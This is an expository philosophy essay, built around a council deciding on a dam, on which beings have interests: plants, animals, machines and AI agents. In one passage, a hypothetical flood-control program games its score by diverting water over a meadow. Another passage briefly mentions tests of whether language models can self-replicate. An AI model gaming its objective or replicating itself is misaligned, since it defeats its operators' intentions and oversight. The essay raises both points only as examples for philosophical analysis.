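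Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, doesn't attempt the reduction. He defines an individual as capable of having rights if and only if its well-being is of ultimate value or it is an "artificial person", such as a corporation. This avoids the difficulty about the university, but it allows some individuals to have rights without having any well-being that matters in itself, which Feinberg's principle was supposed to rule out.

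### From having rights to being affected

Showing that something fails a test for rights doesn't yet show that decisions can't affect it in the sense relevant to the all-affected principle. On Raz's definition, if the willow has a well-being but that well-being has no ultimate value, the dam could make things worse for the willow even though the willow can't have rights.

Feinberg's argument about benefit shows at most that nothing can be good or bad for a being without interests. To show that a decision can't affect such a being, it must also assume that being affected means being made better or worse off. But that assumption is the moral premise in dispute, so an argument that relies on it can't support it.

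The representation reason looks more promising, because the all-affected principle asks for those affected to have a part in the decision. The argument would be:

1. If something can't act politically, it can take part in a decision only through a representative.
2. To take part through a representative is to have one's interests represented.
3. Nobody can represent the interests of something that has none.
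4. So something that can't act politically and has no interests can't take part in a decision at all.
5. A principle about who should take part can't sensibly apply to things that couldn't take part.

Even if this argument works, it shows only that the river couldn't be given what the principle requires, not that the dam leaves the river unaffected. The simple objection about future generations, which Tännsjö tried to answer, had the same form.

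Step 2 extends McCloskey's idea from rights to politics, but it isn't true of all representation. A defendant can tell her lawyer to plead guilty when that is plainly against her interests, and the lawyer who does so still represents her. Feinberg's mouthpiece represents a client in this way, by passing on whatever the client says. Supporters of the interest principle can reply that the defendant does have interests, even if her lawyer isn't serving them, and that the exception doesn't apply to a river, which gives no instructions.

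In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that an agent could be autonomous, and its autonomy could merit respect, even if nothing were good or bad for it. If such an agent is possible, it could instruct a representative, and step 2 would be false in its case.

People who want to represent nature for its value would reject step 2 for another reason. The Planetary Democrats, who want parliamentary seats for ice and rocks, could say that speaking for a thing's value is a way of representing it. Feinberg called people who look after something valuable that has no interests "custodians", and he thought they could have duties. On his view, the members of parliament for ice could vote to save a glacier, and might be right to, but they would not be representing the ice.

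## Does having interests require sentience?

Feinberg's essay leaves it unclear whether interests come from a direction of growth, from the capacity to feel, or from beliefs and desires. *Sentientism* is the view that all and only sentient beings have interests that count morally. It would put the trout on the stakeholder list but not the willow. *Biocentrists* instead hold that every living organism counts morally for its own sake, including organisms that feel nothing.

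### What a being gets out of its life

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers traces sentientism through utilitarian writing about animals, from Jeremy Bentham, who asked in 1789 "Can they suffer?", to Peter Singer, who wrote in 1975 that the capacity to suffer and enjoy things is "a prerequisite for having interests at all".

Cochrane (2007), in *Animal rights and animal experiments*, gives a definition of interests that explains why someone might believe this. He drew the conclusion about plants in his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Moral obligations to non-humans*. The argument goes roughly like this:

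1. An interest is a part of a being's well-being. If something is in a being's interests, it makes that being's life better.
2. Well-being is how a life goes for the individual whose life it is.
3. A being that can't experience anything gets nothing out of being in good condition, and loses nothing when its condition gets worse.
4. So its life can't go well or badly for it, and it has no interests.

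*Delimiting Justice* (Pepper, 2018) discusses the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that we may have a reason to spare a tree simply because that would preserve it. But Kamm doesn't think we would be sparing it for its own sake, because only a conscious being can get something out of continuing to exist.

The argument concerns what a being *can* experience, so someone asleep still has interests. Cochrane's *In Defence of Sentient Rights* says the same about people in temporary comas. He accepts that the few people who have permanently lost all capacity for experience no longer have any interest in how their lives go. He would still restrict what others may do to them, for the sake of their families and wider social values.

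Step 3 needs more support than it usually gets. The emigrant felt nothing when the council gave away her field, yet she seems to have lost something. If so, sentientists have to explain why the willow can't also lose something without feeling it.

The natural explanation is that the emigrant cares about things and the willow doesn't. *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* (Dussault 2018) describes the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory of well-being, which is built on this idea. In Sumner's theory, your attitudes for and against the conditions of your life make up the standpoint from which those conditions are good or bad *for you*. Sumner allows that somebody could, in principle, explain this "for you" without mentioning attitudes, but he thinks nobody has. On his theory, the willow has no interests because it has no standpoint.

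### A good willow, and what is good for a willow

People say that water is good for willows, and they seem to be right. Sentientists usually explain this by distinguishing two kinds of good. *Prudential good* is what is good for a being from the standpoint of its own life. *Perfectionist good* is what makes a thing a good specimen of its kind, whether or not it matters to the thing. Cochrane uses this distinction when he says that whether something makes a being a better specimen is a separate question from whether it is in that being's interests.

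A person can be an excellent specimen of a human being even though her life could have gone better for her. Sumner imagines someone who, near death, is proud of having developed her talents to a high level but wishes she had spent less time on them and more time just hanging out.

If calling water good for a willow means only that water makes it a better willow, the claim is true, but the willow still has no interests. Similarly, *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* allows that a flower might have a good life, but treats the claim that the life was good *for the flower* as something like a category mistake.

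### Biological interests

Biocentrists think that plants have a good that doesn't depend on our standards for what makes a good specimen. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that any being that can benefit or be harmed is a candidate for moral consideration, and that this includes plants. In 1986, Paul Taylor described each organism as "a teleological center of life", meaning that its internal processes and outward behavior all tend to keep it alive, let it reproduce and adapt it to changing conditions.

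Gary Varner made the idea more exact in 1998. Dussault quotes his definition, which comes to this:

- An organism has a *biological interest* in something if and only if that thing would fulfil a biological function of one of its parts.
- An effect of a part is its biological function if and only if the organism has the part because that effect was adaptive for its ancestors.

The willow's leaves capture light, and the tree has them because capturing light helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. It therefore has a biological interest in light. If the reservoir covers its crown, the leaves can no longer capture light, and the tree dies. By this definition, a willow on an island that no human has ever seen has the same interest. The definition also explains how an interest can go unfulfilled, because a leaf under ten metres of murky water still has the function of capturing light.

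This is a better account of the willow than Feinberg's remark that human interests assign plants their functions. (It may also keep out machines, whose functions seem to come from the people who make and use them, though that needs its own discussion.)

Feinberg's example of the gardener suggests how he would answer a basket maker who cuts a willow back to a stump every winter and says that it is thriving. He would reply that only her interest in long, straight shoots is thriving.

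A biocentrist can agree with him about the basket maker without giving up the theory. By Varner's definition, the willow has a biological interest in producing seed, and the basket maker sets back that interest however she describes the result.

A harder problem is that a gardener can make some plants live longer by stopping them from setting seed, and it is unclear whether this is better for them. Varner's definition implies that they have an interest in both setting seed and the things that keep them alive, but it gives no way to weigh one against the other. With a person, we could ask which she cared about more. The lack of an answer for plants would make a willow's interests hard to weigh in some decisions, but not in the decision about the dam, since drowning ends both growth and reproduction.

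### Bees, salmon and comas

Varner thought that we need biological interests to understand animals too. His example is a cat called Nanci, who badly wants to go outside but has an interest in staying in, away from accidents and fleas. The example doesn't prove much, because accidents and fleas also hurt, so a sentientist can explain the cat's interest entirely by what she would otherwise feel.

Dussault looks for cases where a defect makes an animal a worse specimen but leaves it better off. A honeybee's sting is for defending the hive, but a bee that uses it usually dies. A bee with a defective sting would probably live longer and suffer less. Salmon have organs that guide them back to their home river to spawn, and most of them die there. A salmon that stayed at sea because its sense of direction failed might do better.

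Dussault concludes that an animal's welfare doesn't consist of its functions. They usually promote its welfare, so the two are easy to confuse. He then argues that it would be odd if the same kind of functioning counted as excellence in a salmon and as welfare in a willow.

This seems right about what matters most to the bee. But Varner held that sentient animals have both biological interests and interests based on their desires, so he could reply that the bee has a biological interest in stinging and much stronger interests against it. The willow would have only biological interests, with nothing to outweigh them.

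Our reactions to some human cases also support Varner's view. Suppose a person who has permanently lost consciousness gets a lung infection. Her lungs still have a function, so on Varner's view the infection sets back one of her interests, whereas on Cochrane's view she has no interests left. Anyone who thinks the infection is bad for *her*, and not only for her family, has some reason to believe in biological interests.

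Dussault proposes, as a compromise, that the willow has health but not welfare. Health and welfare can diverge in people too. If someone who will never want children gets a disease whose only effect is to make her sterile, she is less healthy and probably better off. Biologists also talk about plant diseases without suggesting that plants have experiences. Dussault thinks having health may be enough to make something a candidate for moral consideration. He admits he hasn't shown this, because it depends on whether it makes sense to care about and respect something that has health but no welfare. If it does, the willow could be on the stakeholder list because it has a good that the council must consider, even if we don't call that good an interest.

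Sentientists reply that nobody has explained why such a good should matter. *Defending Sentientism* grants that avoiding damage helps an organism survive, but denies that this is a moral reason for anything and leaves it to critics to show why processes without consciousness have value. Pepper also thinks biocentrists have more explaining to do, at least if they want rights for plants. If plants had a right to life, we would wrong a plant every time we ate one, and would have some obligation to look for other food.

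That consequence is hard to accept, but it follows from giving plants a right to life, not from saying they have interests. A council could count the willow's drowning as a small loss to the willow and still build the dam, and people could accept that vegetables have interests and still eat them.

### Beings that think but feel no pleasure or pain

Sentience may be the right test for having interests, but the word can mean either the capacity to have any experience at all or the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Singer's remark about suffering and enjoyment refers to the second. The two capacities seem to occur together in every animal we know well, but Chalmers imagines a species that has experiences, none of which feel good or bad.

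He calls its members philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They can still have projects. A Vulcan might spend its life on science because it judges science important, though its discoveries give it no joy.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a being without the capacity for pleasure or suffering, to save an hour's drive. He also thinks that nobody should kill five Vulcans to save one human being. If he is right, a being can have *moral status*, which means that it matters in moral decisions for its own sake, without that capacity. Chalmers mostly discusses moral status because he finds his intuitions about it clearer than those about well-being. But he finds it natural to suppose that a being has moral status if and only if things can be good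 or bad for it. If so, Vulcans would have interests too.

He adds an argument for readers who don't share the intuition. Imagine people whose feelings are all extremely faint.

- If they matter about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how removing the last trace of feeling could make such an enormous moral difference.
- If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than excitable people, which Chalmers finds obviously false.

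The first half of this dilemma is a problem for any view that sets a threshold, including one that sets it at consciousness. The second half seems stronger, since hardly anyone would want to rank people by how intensely they feel.

The philosopher Declan Smithies objects that Vulcans wouldn't have desires, because desiring something involves feeling pleasure or satisfaction when one gets it, or perhaps when one expects to. Without desires, they would arguably have no interests. Chalmers replies that we do many mundane things without any accompanying feeling, and that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's system for wanting from its system for liking and argue that each can work without the other. His reply seems plausible, because a Vulcan that plans experiments for years and changes the plan when one fails very much appears to want an answer.

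Chalmers is much less sure whether consciousness of any kind is enough for moral status. Smithies describes a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. The blob is indifferent to the brightness, and Smithies thinks we can't make its life go better or worse. Chalmers leans towards giving it partial moral status, but admits the case is weak. If he had to exclude the blob, he would require a capacity to feel good or bad, to think consciously, or to act consciously, which the Vulcans would still meet.

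### Goals without experience

If the Vulcan has interests largely because it has projects, it is less clear why it must also be conscious. Many philosophers think well-being is at least partly a matter of getting what one wants, and some wants seem to be unconscious. Feinberg, too, required desires and beliefs for having interests but did not require experiences.

Philosophers test this with another imaginary being, the zombie, which is as much like a human as possible but has no experiences. A common view is that a belief or desire is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. If so, a zombie has both, and it would have interests by Feinberg's stricter test but not by Singer's.

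Chalmers allows, for the sake of argument, that zombies have desires. Even so, he would divert a runaway trolley from one conscious human into five zombies. He finds it harder to choose between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he isn't certain that zombies don't matter. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of the chicken.

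Chalmers thinks desires need consciousness because things can only be meaningful *to* a conscious being, though he calls this explanation speculative. On this view, getting what one wants can be valuable beyond any experience of getting it, but only for someone to whom things can mean something. This would fill the gap in the sentientist argument about the emigrant, who lost something without feeling the loss. Chalmers also allows that zombies and forests might have a lesser kind of well-being that means nothing to them.

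Most philosophers who write about this question think having interests requires some form of consciousness. Shepherd (2024) says in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* that few believe something can matter morally in its own right without consciousness. Kammerer is an exception, and argues in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that consciousness probably has no special moral significance.

Plants, unlike zombies, are real, though their goals are much simpler than those zombies would pursue. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, describes a 2019 experiment on the evening primrose. When researchers played the sound of a flying bee, the flowers vibrated and made their nectar sweeter within three minutes, probably to attract pollinators. The flowers didn't respond to higher-pitched sounds. Godfrey-Smith doubts that plants feel anything, since he thinks experience depends on nervous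 systems. But he thinks the primrose is seeking its own good by tracking its surroundings, and that this good isn't inherently different in kind from one an animal seeks through feelings.

This is a problem for two recent theories that connect what we owe animals to their agency. Martha Nussbaum holds that injustice consists in wrongly thwarting a creature's striving, and Christine Korsgaard gives weight to each creature's pursuit of its own good. Both theories cover only sentient animals. Nussbaum contrasts creatures that have felt desires with things that react mechanically, but Godfrey-Smith objects that the primrose fits neither description. Korsgaard concedes that if plants differ from animals only in degree, they might have a morally significant good.

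Godfrey-Smith accepts something close to what he calls the *Sentience Principle*, though one might expect him to become a biocentrist at this point: "All and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration." The word "worthy" allows him to say that plants have goods of their own which we needn't consider. He thinks we discover which beings are sentient but decide, for reasons, how far moral concern extends. People developed respect for agency in their dealings with one another, and he sees little motivation for extending it to a primrose, because what a primrose does is so remote from that setting. He doesn't claim that we are forced to accept this conclusion.

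He seems more candid than someone who claims that nothing is good for a plant. His position is also harder for the biocentrist to refute, though it leaves more room to argue about whether a plant's good matters. If the willow has a good and the council may ignore it, the reason must be that goods without experience don't matter, and that is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the definition of an interest alone.

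### Unequal minds and equal standing

Sentientists often add that all sentient beings have *equal* moral worth. Valadez argues in *Problems with Sentientist Politics* that sentience varies too much between animals to support this. A chimpanzee understands its place in a complicated society, whereas a crab or a toad has no such relationships. In one experiment, a dolphin named Natua had to tell high sounds from low ones and could press a button to skip a trial. He pressed it when the sounds were hard to tell apart, which suggests that he knew he was unsure. Fish probably have much less of this self-awareness.

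Valadez directs the objection at Cochrane's 2018 book *Sentientist Politics*. Cochrane refuses to base moral worth on moral agency because some people have more agency than others, so their worth would also come in degrees. Valadez asks why the same isn't true of sentience. Cochrane's answer in the book was that a being either has interests or doesn't. Valadez borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Federico Zuolo: someone either has money or doesn't, but some people have a lot more of it than others.

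The counterexample works against the argument as stated, though Cochrane's later reply, in *In Defence of Sentient Rights*, is more careful. He grants that a gorilla's experiences differ from a goldfish's in type and probably in intensity, and that the gorilla may have a stronger interest in going on living. But he thinks an animal either has or lacks the *capacity* to have experiences that feel good or bad. Equal worth, he argues, depends on having this capacity, because it makes an animal a distinct subject with a point of view, and a drowsy or dim-witted person is no less a subject than an alert genius.

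The lamp may not be a good comparison. Godfrey-Smith thinks sentience probably emerged by degrees, perhaps with no moment when it switched on. He would accept that the interests of more clearly sentient beings deserve more consideration. In *More Equal Than Others*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, the legal scholar Raffael Fasel doubts that anyone has settled whether sentience is binary.

As a fallback, Cochrane argues that even if sentience does come in degrees, we could pick a threshold and treat everyone above it as equals, much as John Rawls did with the capacities that make someone a moral person. Any threshold risks being arbitrary, but Cochrane argues that his would be easier to defend than Rawls's because sentience is a single capacity, whereas moral personhood combines empathy, reasoning, a sense of oneself over time and several others.

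Equal worth would still leave much inequality in practice. Cochrane allows people to kill animals when they must to survive, because the people have a stronger interest in living. Valadez objects that if a starving family may eat a fish because of the kind of life each can lead, little is left of the fish's equality. He would prefer to recognise levels of moral status openly, based on how vulnerable animals are and what they need to develop, not on how valuable they are. But he doesn't object to giving sentient animals a place in the political community. His argument could reduce the weight that the council gives to the trout without excluding it from consideration.

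## If plants have interests, do machines and buildings have them too?

The controller on the old weir presumably feels nothing as it moves the gate to keep the river at a set level. But the willow presumably feels nothing either, and biocentrists think it has interests all the same. The parity argument extends this reasoning to machines:

1. The willow has interests because it is goal-directed, meaning that its organisation keeps it tending towards some state, such as staying alive.
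2. The controller is goal-directed too.
3. No difference between them bears on whether they have interests.
4. So the controller has interests.

Most philosophers who discuss the argument run it backwards. They find step 4 absurd and infer that step 1 is false.

Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, argues that machines pose a problem for people who want rights for rivers and forests. These people might adopt the biocentrist view that being goal-directed is enough for having a welfare, but then cars, radiators and machine learning algorithms would have one too, because damage can stop them from reaching their goals. Williams adds that goals are harder to find in an ecosystem than in a single plant. Someone who relied on this test could therefore end up representing the weir's controller but not the river.

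### What makes something a function

The stone bridge doesn't regulate anything, so it isn't goal-directed in the way the controller is. But its arches are there to carry the road, and the usual explanation of a willow's goals applies to them too.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the *selected-effect* account, this is because only pumping helped the animal's ancestors. Varner's definition of biological interests relies on this account. The philosopher John Basl, who has developed the argument furthest, partly with Ronald Sandler, relies on it too. As Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Basl holds that something is good for a plant if and only if it promotes one of the plant's ends, and that those ends are whatever selection favoured in its ancestors.

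A mason chose arches because they bear weight, so the arches, like the willow's leaves, are there because of what they do. According to Dunnington's review of Basl's 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl accepts the implication that even corkscrews have a welfare.

### Looking for a difference

Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls it a "central dogma" of environmental ethics that organisms have interests and artefacts don't. Its defenders have mainly appealed to natural selection, to whose goals they are, and to self-maintenance. The controller is an easy case for all of these, so it helps to try some harder ones:

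| | Did natural selection produce its goals? | Are its goals its own? | Does it maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weir controller | no | apparently not | no |
| Blueberry bush bred for its fruit | partly | many of them | yes |
| Microbe engineered from scratch | no | apparently | yes |
| Program whose goals arose in training | no | unclear | not much |

Varner thought that organisms differ from machines because natural selection gives their parts functions, whereas a machine's functions come from its designers' intentions. But it is hard to see why this difference matters. If engineers built a microbe that had no ancestors, Varner's definition would imply that running out of food wasn't bad for it, although it would starve just as a natural microbe would. The philosopher Mark Bedau has also argued that populations of clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection. If he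 is right, the definition could imply that crystals have interests, which nobody believes.

If we drop the word "natural" and count any selection process, the trained program probably qualifies, because training repeatedly changes a program and keeps the changes that improve its score. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that a selective process of this kind gave a language model's internal representations their capacity to carry information.

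Taylor appealed instead to whose goals they are. He thought that a machine's goals derive from its makers' purposes, while an organism's goals are original to it. This sounds right about the controller, which holds the water wherever somebody set it. Basl and Sandler replied, as Moosavi reports, that "derive" could mean either of two things and that neither helps:

- *The thing exists to serve somebody else.* So does a farm sheep, and it is still bad for the sheep if someone breaks its legs.
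- *We can't explain its goals without mentioning somebody else's intentions.* But parents influence what their children go on to want, and the children's goals are still their own.

Both examples involve sentient beings, so a sentientist could explain them by the sheep's pain and the child's desires. The blueberry bush is a better test. Growers bred it to produce more and tastier fruit, but alkaline soil still stunts it and makes it prone to disease. A biocentrist can hardly deny that this is bad for the bush.

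Moosavi defends Taylor's distinction with a *value-based* account of functions, on which calling something a function already implies that it does some good for someone or something. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is the effect we want from it. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every function has a beneficiary.
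2. Some functions of a willow's parts don't depend on benefits to anyone else.
3. So the willow itself must be the beneficiary.
4. The controller's functions do depend on benefits to people, so we have no reason to think that they benefit the controller.

This gives sensible answers about breeding and engineering. A Merino sheep's long wool has the function of supplying us with material for textiles, but its heart would have a function even if we had no use for sheep. Similarly, engineers may want a microbe for a chemical it produces, but the parts that keep it alive have functions regardless of what the engineers want.

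The difficulty is step 1, because someone who prefers the selected-effect account can say that leaves have the function of capturing light without implying that this is good for anything. Moosavi concedes that her argument fails without the value-based account. She says the argument brings out commitments that people may already have, rather than deriving interests from purely descriptive facts.

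The trained program is also a problem for her. Suppose engineers replace the old controller with a program that learns to prevent floods by trial and error, scored by a gauge on the bank. It might learn to keep the gauge dry by sending the water over a meadow, which nobody wanted. This is a small example of the alignment problem, which Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe as the problem of preventing a mismatch between the goals of AI systems and our own. Such mismatches couldn't occur if a system's goals were always the ones its makers had in mind.

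If keeping the gauge dry is one of the program's ends, nobody outside the program seems to benefit from it, so Moosavi's reasoning suggests that the program itself benefits. She could reply that keeping the gauge dry is just something the program does, not one of its ends. But a sentientist can say the same about the willow's growth.

That leaves self-maintenance. A willow can heal after losing a branch, but someone has to replace the controller's rusted parts. On the *organisational* account of functions, which builds on this difference, a part's function is its contribution to a loop that helps keep the part itself going. The heart, for example, pumps the blood that feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own. The bush and the microbe have functions in this sense, but the bridge and the controller don't.

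But flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves, so supporters of the account add further conditions, such as having distinct parts that make distinct contributions. The philosopher Justin Garson answers with the example of panic disorder. A panic attack makes someone worry about having another and watch their body for signs of one. They also avoid the place where it happened, so they have fewer chances to discover that their fears were mistaken. Each of these responses helps keep the disorder going, yet doctors regard them as something going wrong.

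In a simpler example from Bedau, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and creates a backwash, which pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but staying does the stick no good. Moosavi infers that causal facts about how something persists can't show that persisting is good for it. If she is right, the willow's ability to repair itself doesn't establish that it has interests.

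Requiring self-maintenance may not exclude machines for long, either. Computers already speed up their fans when they get hot, and Bradley and Saad mention 2023 tests of whether language models with tools can replicate themselves.

### What to give up

One response to the parity argument is to hold that only sentient beings have interests. This removes the controller, the bridge and the corkscrew from the stakeholder list, but it also removes the willow. Anyone who was sure that drowning is bad for the willow will probably reject this response.

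Basl accepts that both the willow and artefacts have interests, but denies that these interests matter morally. His earlier paper, *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, distinguishes *psychological interests*, which require a capacity for attitudes, from *teleo interests*, which a thing has because its parts serve ends. He argued there that we can ignore the teleo interests of current machines in practice. According to Moosavi, his reasons are that we normally treat machines as their functions require anyway, and that our psychological interests take precedence when they conflict with a machine's interests. She objects that people do use machines for other purposes, and that he hasn't explained why even a passing whim should take precedence.

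In his book, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. She seems to have no obligation to spare them. But, as Moosavi points out, she would also have no such obligation if artefacts had no interests.

A milder version gives such interests a little weight. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* proposes a pyramid of moral status, in which things with a good of their own have a low level of status and sentient things have a higher one. The council would then need to know how the levels compare. If a thermostat counted for a millionth as much as a trout, more than a million thermostats would together count for more than the trout. To avoid this, the council would have to give thermostats no weight, or hold that no number of them could outweigh a trout.

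Basl's position also creates a problem for the usual reading of the all-affected principle. If the bridge has interests, a rule that only beings with interests can be affected doesn't exclude it. The council would need another rule about whose interests count, and would have to defend that rule separately.

The remaining option is to defend a principled difference between plants and machines. Moosavi's is the most promising, because it implies that the willow has interests and the controller doesn't, without depending on how either came to exist. But it works only if functions always benefit something, and a person who doubts that anything is good for a willow has little reason to accept that they do.

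### AI agents with beliefs and desires

The controller has no beliefs or desires, so it fails Feinberg's stricter test, as the willow does. Some AI systems might pass it. A *language agent* combines a large language model with other components that let it remember, plan and choose actions. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that some existing language agents can have well-being, even if they have no experiences. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, discusses their case, which goes roughly as follows:

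1. On some leading theories of well-being, people can benefit from things they don't experience, such as getting what they want.
2. Language agents have beliefs and desires, so they can get what they want.
3. Anything that can possess a good of this kind can have well-being.
4. So language agents can have well-being, whether or not they are conscious.

Several replies target the first two steps. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of the main theories don't imply that current systems have well-being. *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025) argues that the behaviour and architecture of language agents cast doubt on whether they have the right kind of mental states. By contrast, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* says that a system with internal representations and robust dispositions to act would have beliefs and desires. *Taking AI Welfare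 Seriously* (2024) is more cautious than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, claiming only that the technology exists to create key properties of systems with well-being.

Veit grants for the sake of argument that an unconscious system could have preferences, but attacks step 3. That step has some appeal. The emigrant became worse off without feeling any different, so the philosopher Eden Lin asks why something that never feels anything couldn't also become better or worse off.

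Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use zombies, which have no conscious experience, to argue that consciousness isn't a separate requirement for having well-being. Suppose we doubt that a zombie benefits from getting what it wants. Giving it a single unchanging experience of a plain white visual field doesn't seem to make its satisfied desires any more valuable to it, and they think a constant mild pleasure wouldn't either.

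Veit replies that the pleasure makes no difference to the value of those desires because it is unrelated to them. If the zombie felt satisfaction when it achieved its goals, we would think that achieving them made it better off. He also compares AI agents to plants. Health is plausibly one of the things that make a life go well, but he thinks, as Dussault does, that plants can be healthy without having a welfare.

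The point about satisfaction is good, though someone could say that the satisfaction itself benefits the zombie. The comparison with plants will persuade only people who already deny that plants have welfare, because a biocentrist would apply step 3 to the willow. Others who share Veit's conclusion have often said less in its defence. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, respondents who thought welfare required subjective experience said very little about other possible sources of welfare, such as goals and preferences.

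Mogensen (2024) argues in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that the dispute has relied on too simple an idea of desire. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it. You did what you were most motivated to do, but you still seem to have sacrificed something. Mogensen calls wanting in this motivational sense *behavioural desire*. He contrasts it with *attitudinal desire*, which involves a positive emotion or similar state directed at the thing you want. He argues that only satisfying attitudinal desires makes anyone better off.

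There are good reasons to think a company can have behavioural desires of its own, but, as Mogensen says, nobody feels sympathy for Samsung.

This still doesn't make consciousness a requirement, because Mogensen thinks that emotions may be unconscious. In one set of experiments, psychologists showed thirsty people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces changed how much of a lemon-lime drink people poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. He also considers a story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan about robots that have no experiences but make friends and raise families. A scientist captures a small robot to cut it open, and its mother begs for its life. Kagan thinks that killing it would be wrong because the robots are agents. Mogensen cautiously shares the intuition but attributes it to the robots' apparent emotions.

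An AI agent could therefore pursue goals very capably and still not benefit from achieving them. Many theories hold that emotion involves monitoring the state of one's own body, and language models typically have no body to monitor. If those theories are right, these models may lack the emotions that attitudinal desire requires, even if they are conscious. But Mogensen worries that the theories may describe only how emotions arise in biological brains, and that a machine could have emotions in some other way.

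## Should beings that may or may not be sentient be on the list?

If sentience is the test, the trout probably belongs on the stakeholder list and the stone bridge doesn't. The crayfish is a harder case, because nobody knows for certain whether it feels anything. The builders would have to drain a stretch of the riverbed to lay the dam's foundations, and the crayfish there would dry out and die. The council must vote long before biologists agree on whether they would feel it.

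The council can err by leaving out the crayfish when they can suffer, or by including them when they feel nothing. Taking precautions means accepting a higher risk of the second error to reduce the risk of the first.

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 caught an illness that inflamed her brain and left her unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians wrongly presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she reported that she had been in pain and terrified. If she had been unconscious, explaining the tube would have wasted only a little time.

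Defenders of precaution add that people who profit from using animals have a motive to believe that animals feel nothing, so people probably overlook sentience more often than they see it where there is none. Overlooking it is also usually the worse mistake, because it means treating a sentient being as a thing.

But the second mistake can also do harm, and the harm may fall on beings that certainly do feel. If the council gave up the dam for the sake of worms that felt nothing, the town would lose its electricity for no reason. Giving AI systems more freedom for their own sake might make them harder to control, which could endanger people. The case for precaution is therefore much stronger when little has to be given up, as it would be if somebody netted the crayfish and moved them upstream first.

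### Candidates for sentience

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, suggests that decision-makers stop asking whether a being is sentient and ask instead whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither (*Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, 2025).

- A *sentience candidate* is a being for which the evidence does two things. It makes sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being, and it is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions.
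- An *investigation priority* falls short of this, but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

A being should be on the list only if there is positive evidence that it is sentient. Being unable to rule out sentience isn't enough, because that standard would currently exclude nothing. Birch thinks policy should take seriously a range of scientific views about which brain mechanisms sentience requires. These range from the view that it requires mechanisms found only in primates to the view that it requires only a midbrain, or something that does a similar job in an animal without one.

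Experts would decide which beings are candidates, but not what to do about them. Weighing electricity against the possible suffering of crayfish involves a conflict of values, and Birch doesn't think that scientists or ethicists have any special authority to settle it. He would give the question to a panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens, who would ask four things about each proposed measure:

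1. Is it *permissible in principle*, given human rights and the society's shared values?
2. Is it *adequate*, meaning that it brings the risk down to an acceptable level, or as low as any permissible option can?
3. Is it *reasonably necessary*, or does it impose costs beyond what an adequate response needs?
4. Is it *consistent*, for example in how it treats crayfish and fish, and does it avoid creating some equally serious new risk?

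The panel might find that doing nothing for the crayfish was inadequate, that cancelling the dam went beyond what was reasonably necessary, and that moving the crayfish passed all four tests. Elected representatives could still amend or overturn the panel's recommendation.

The panel could also add members to speak for animals, but it wouldn't have to. Birch thinks people will have more confidence in a wider circle if they choose it themselves. This brings back part of the boundary problem, since an all-human panel decides whether the crayfish get a spokesperson. But the experts have already put the crayfish on the list, so the panel has to consider them even if nobody speaks for them.

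### Crabs, lobsters and octopuses in British law

In 2020 the UK environment department, Defra, commissioned a review of the evidence of sentience in two groups of invertebrates: cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and crayfish. According to Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), Parliament amended its animal sentience bill to include both groups after the review came out.

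Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and used eight criteria. Three concern anatomy:

- nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli
- brain regions that integrate different kinds of information
- connections between the two

The other five concern how the animal responds and behaves:

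- anaesthetics or painkillers change its responses
- it trades off a threat against a possible reward
- it protects itself flexibly when injured or threatened
- it learns associations, beyond merely getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it
- it values anaesthetics or painkillers when injured

Hermit crabs given an electric shock weigh its voltage against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon to escape it. In another experiment, octopuses used their beaks to scrape the part of the body where they had received a harmful stimulus. They came to avoid the chamber where they had felt its effects and to prefer one where they had felt the effects of a local anaesthetic.

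None of the criteria proves sentience by itself. An animal that felt nothing could easily have nociceptors, for example. So for each group, Birch and colleagues counted the criteria they judged, with high or very high confidence, that it met. They treated seven or more as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, and three or four as substantial evidence.

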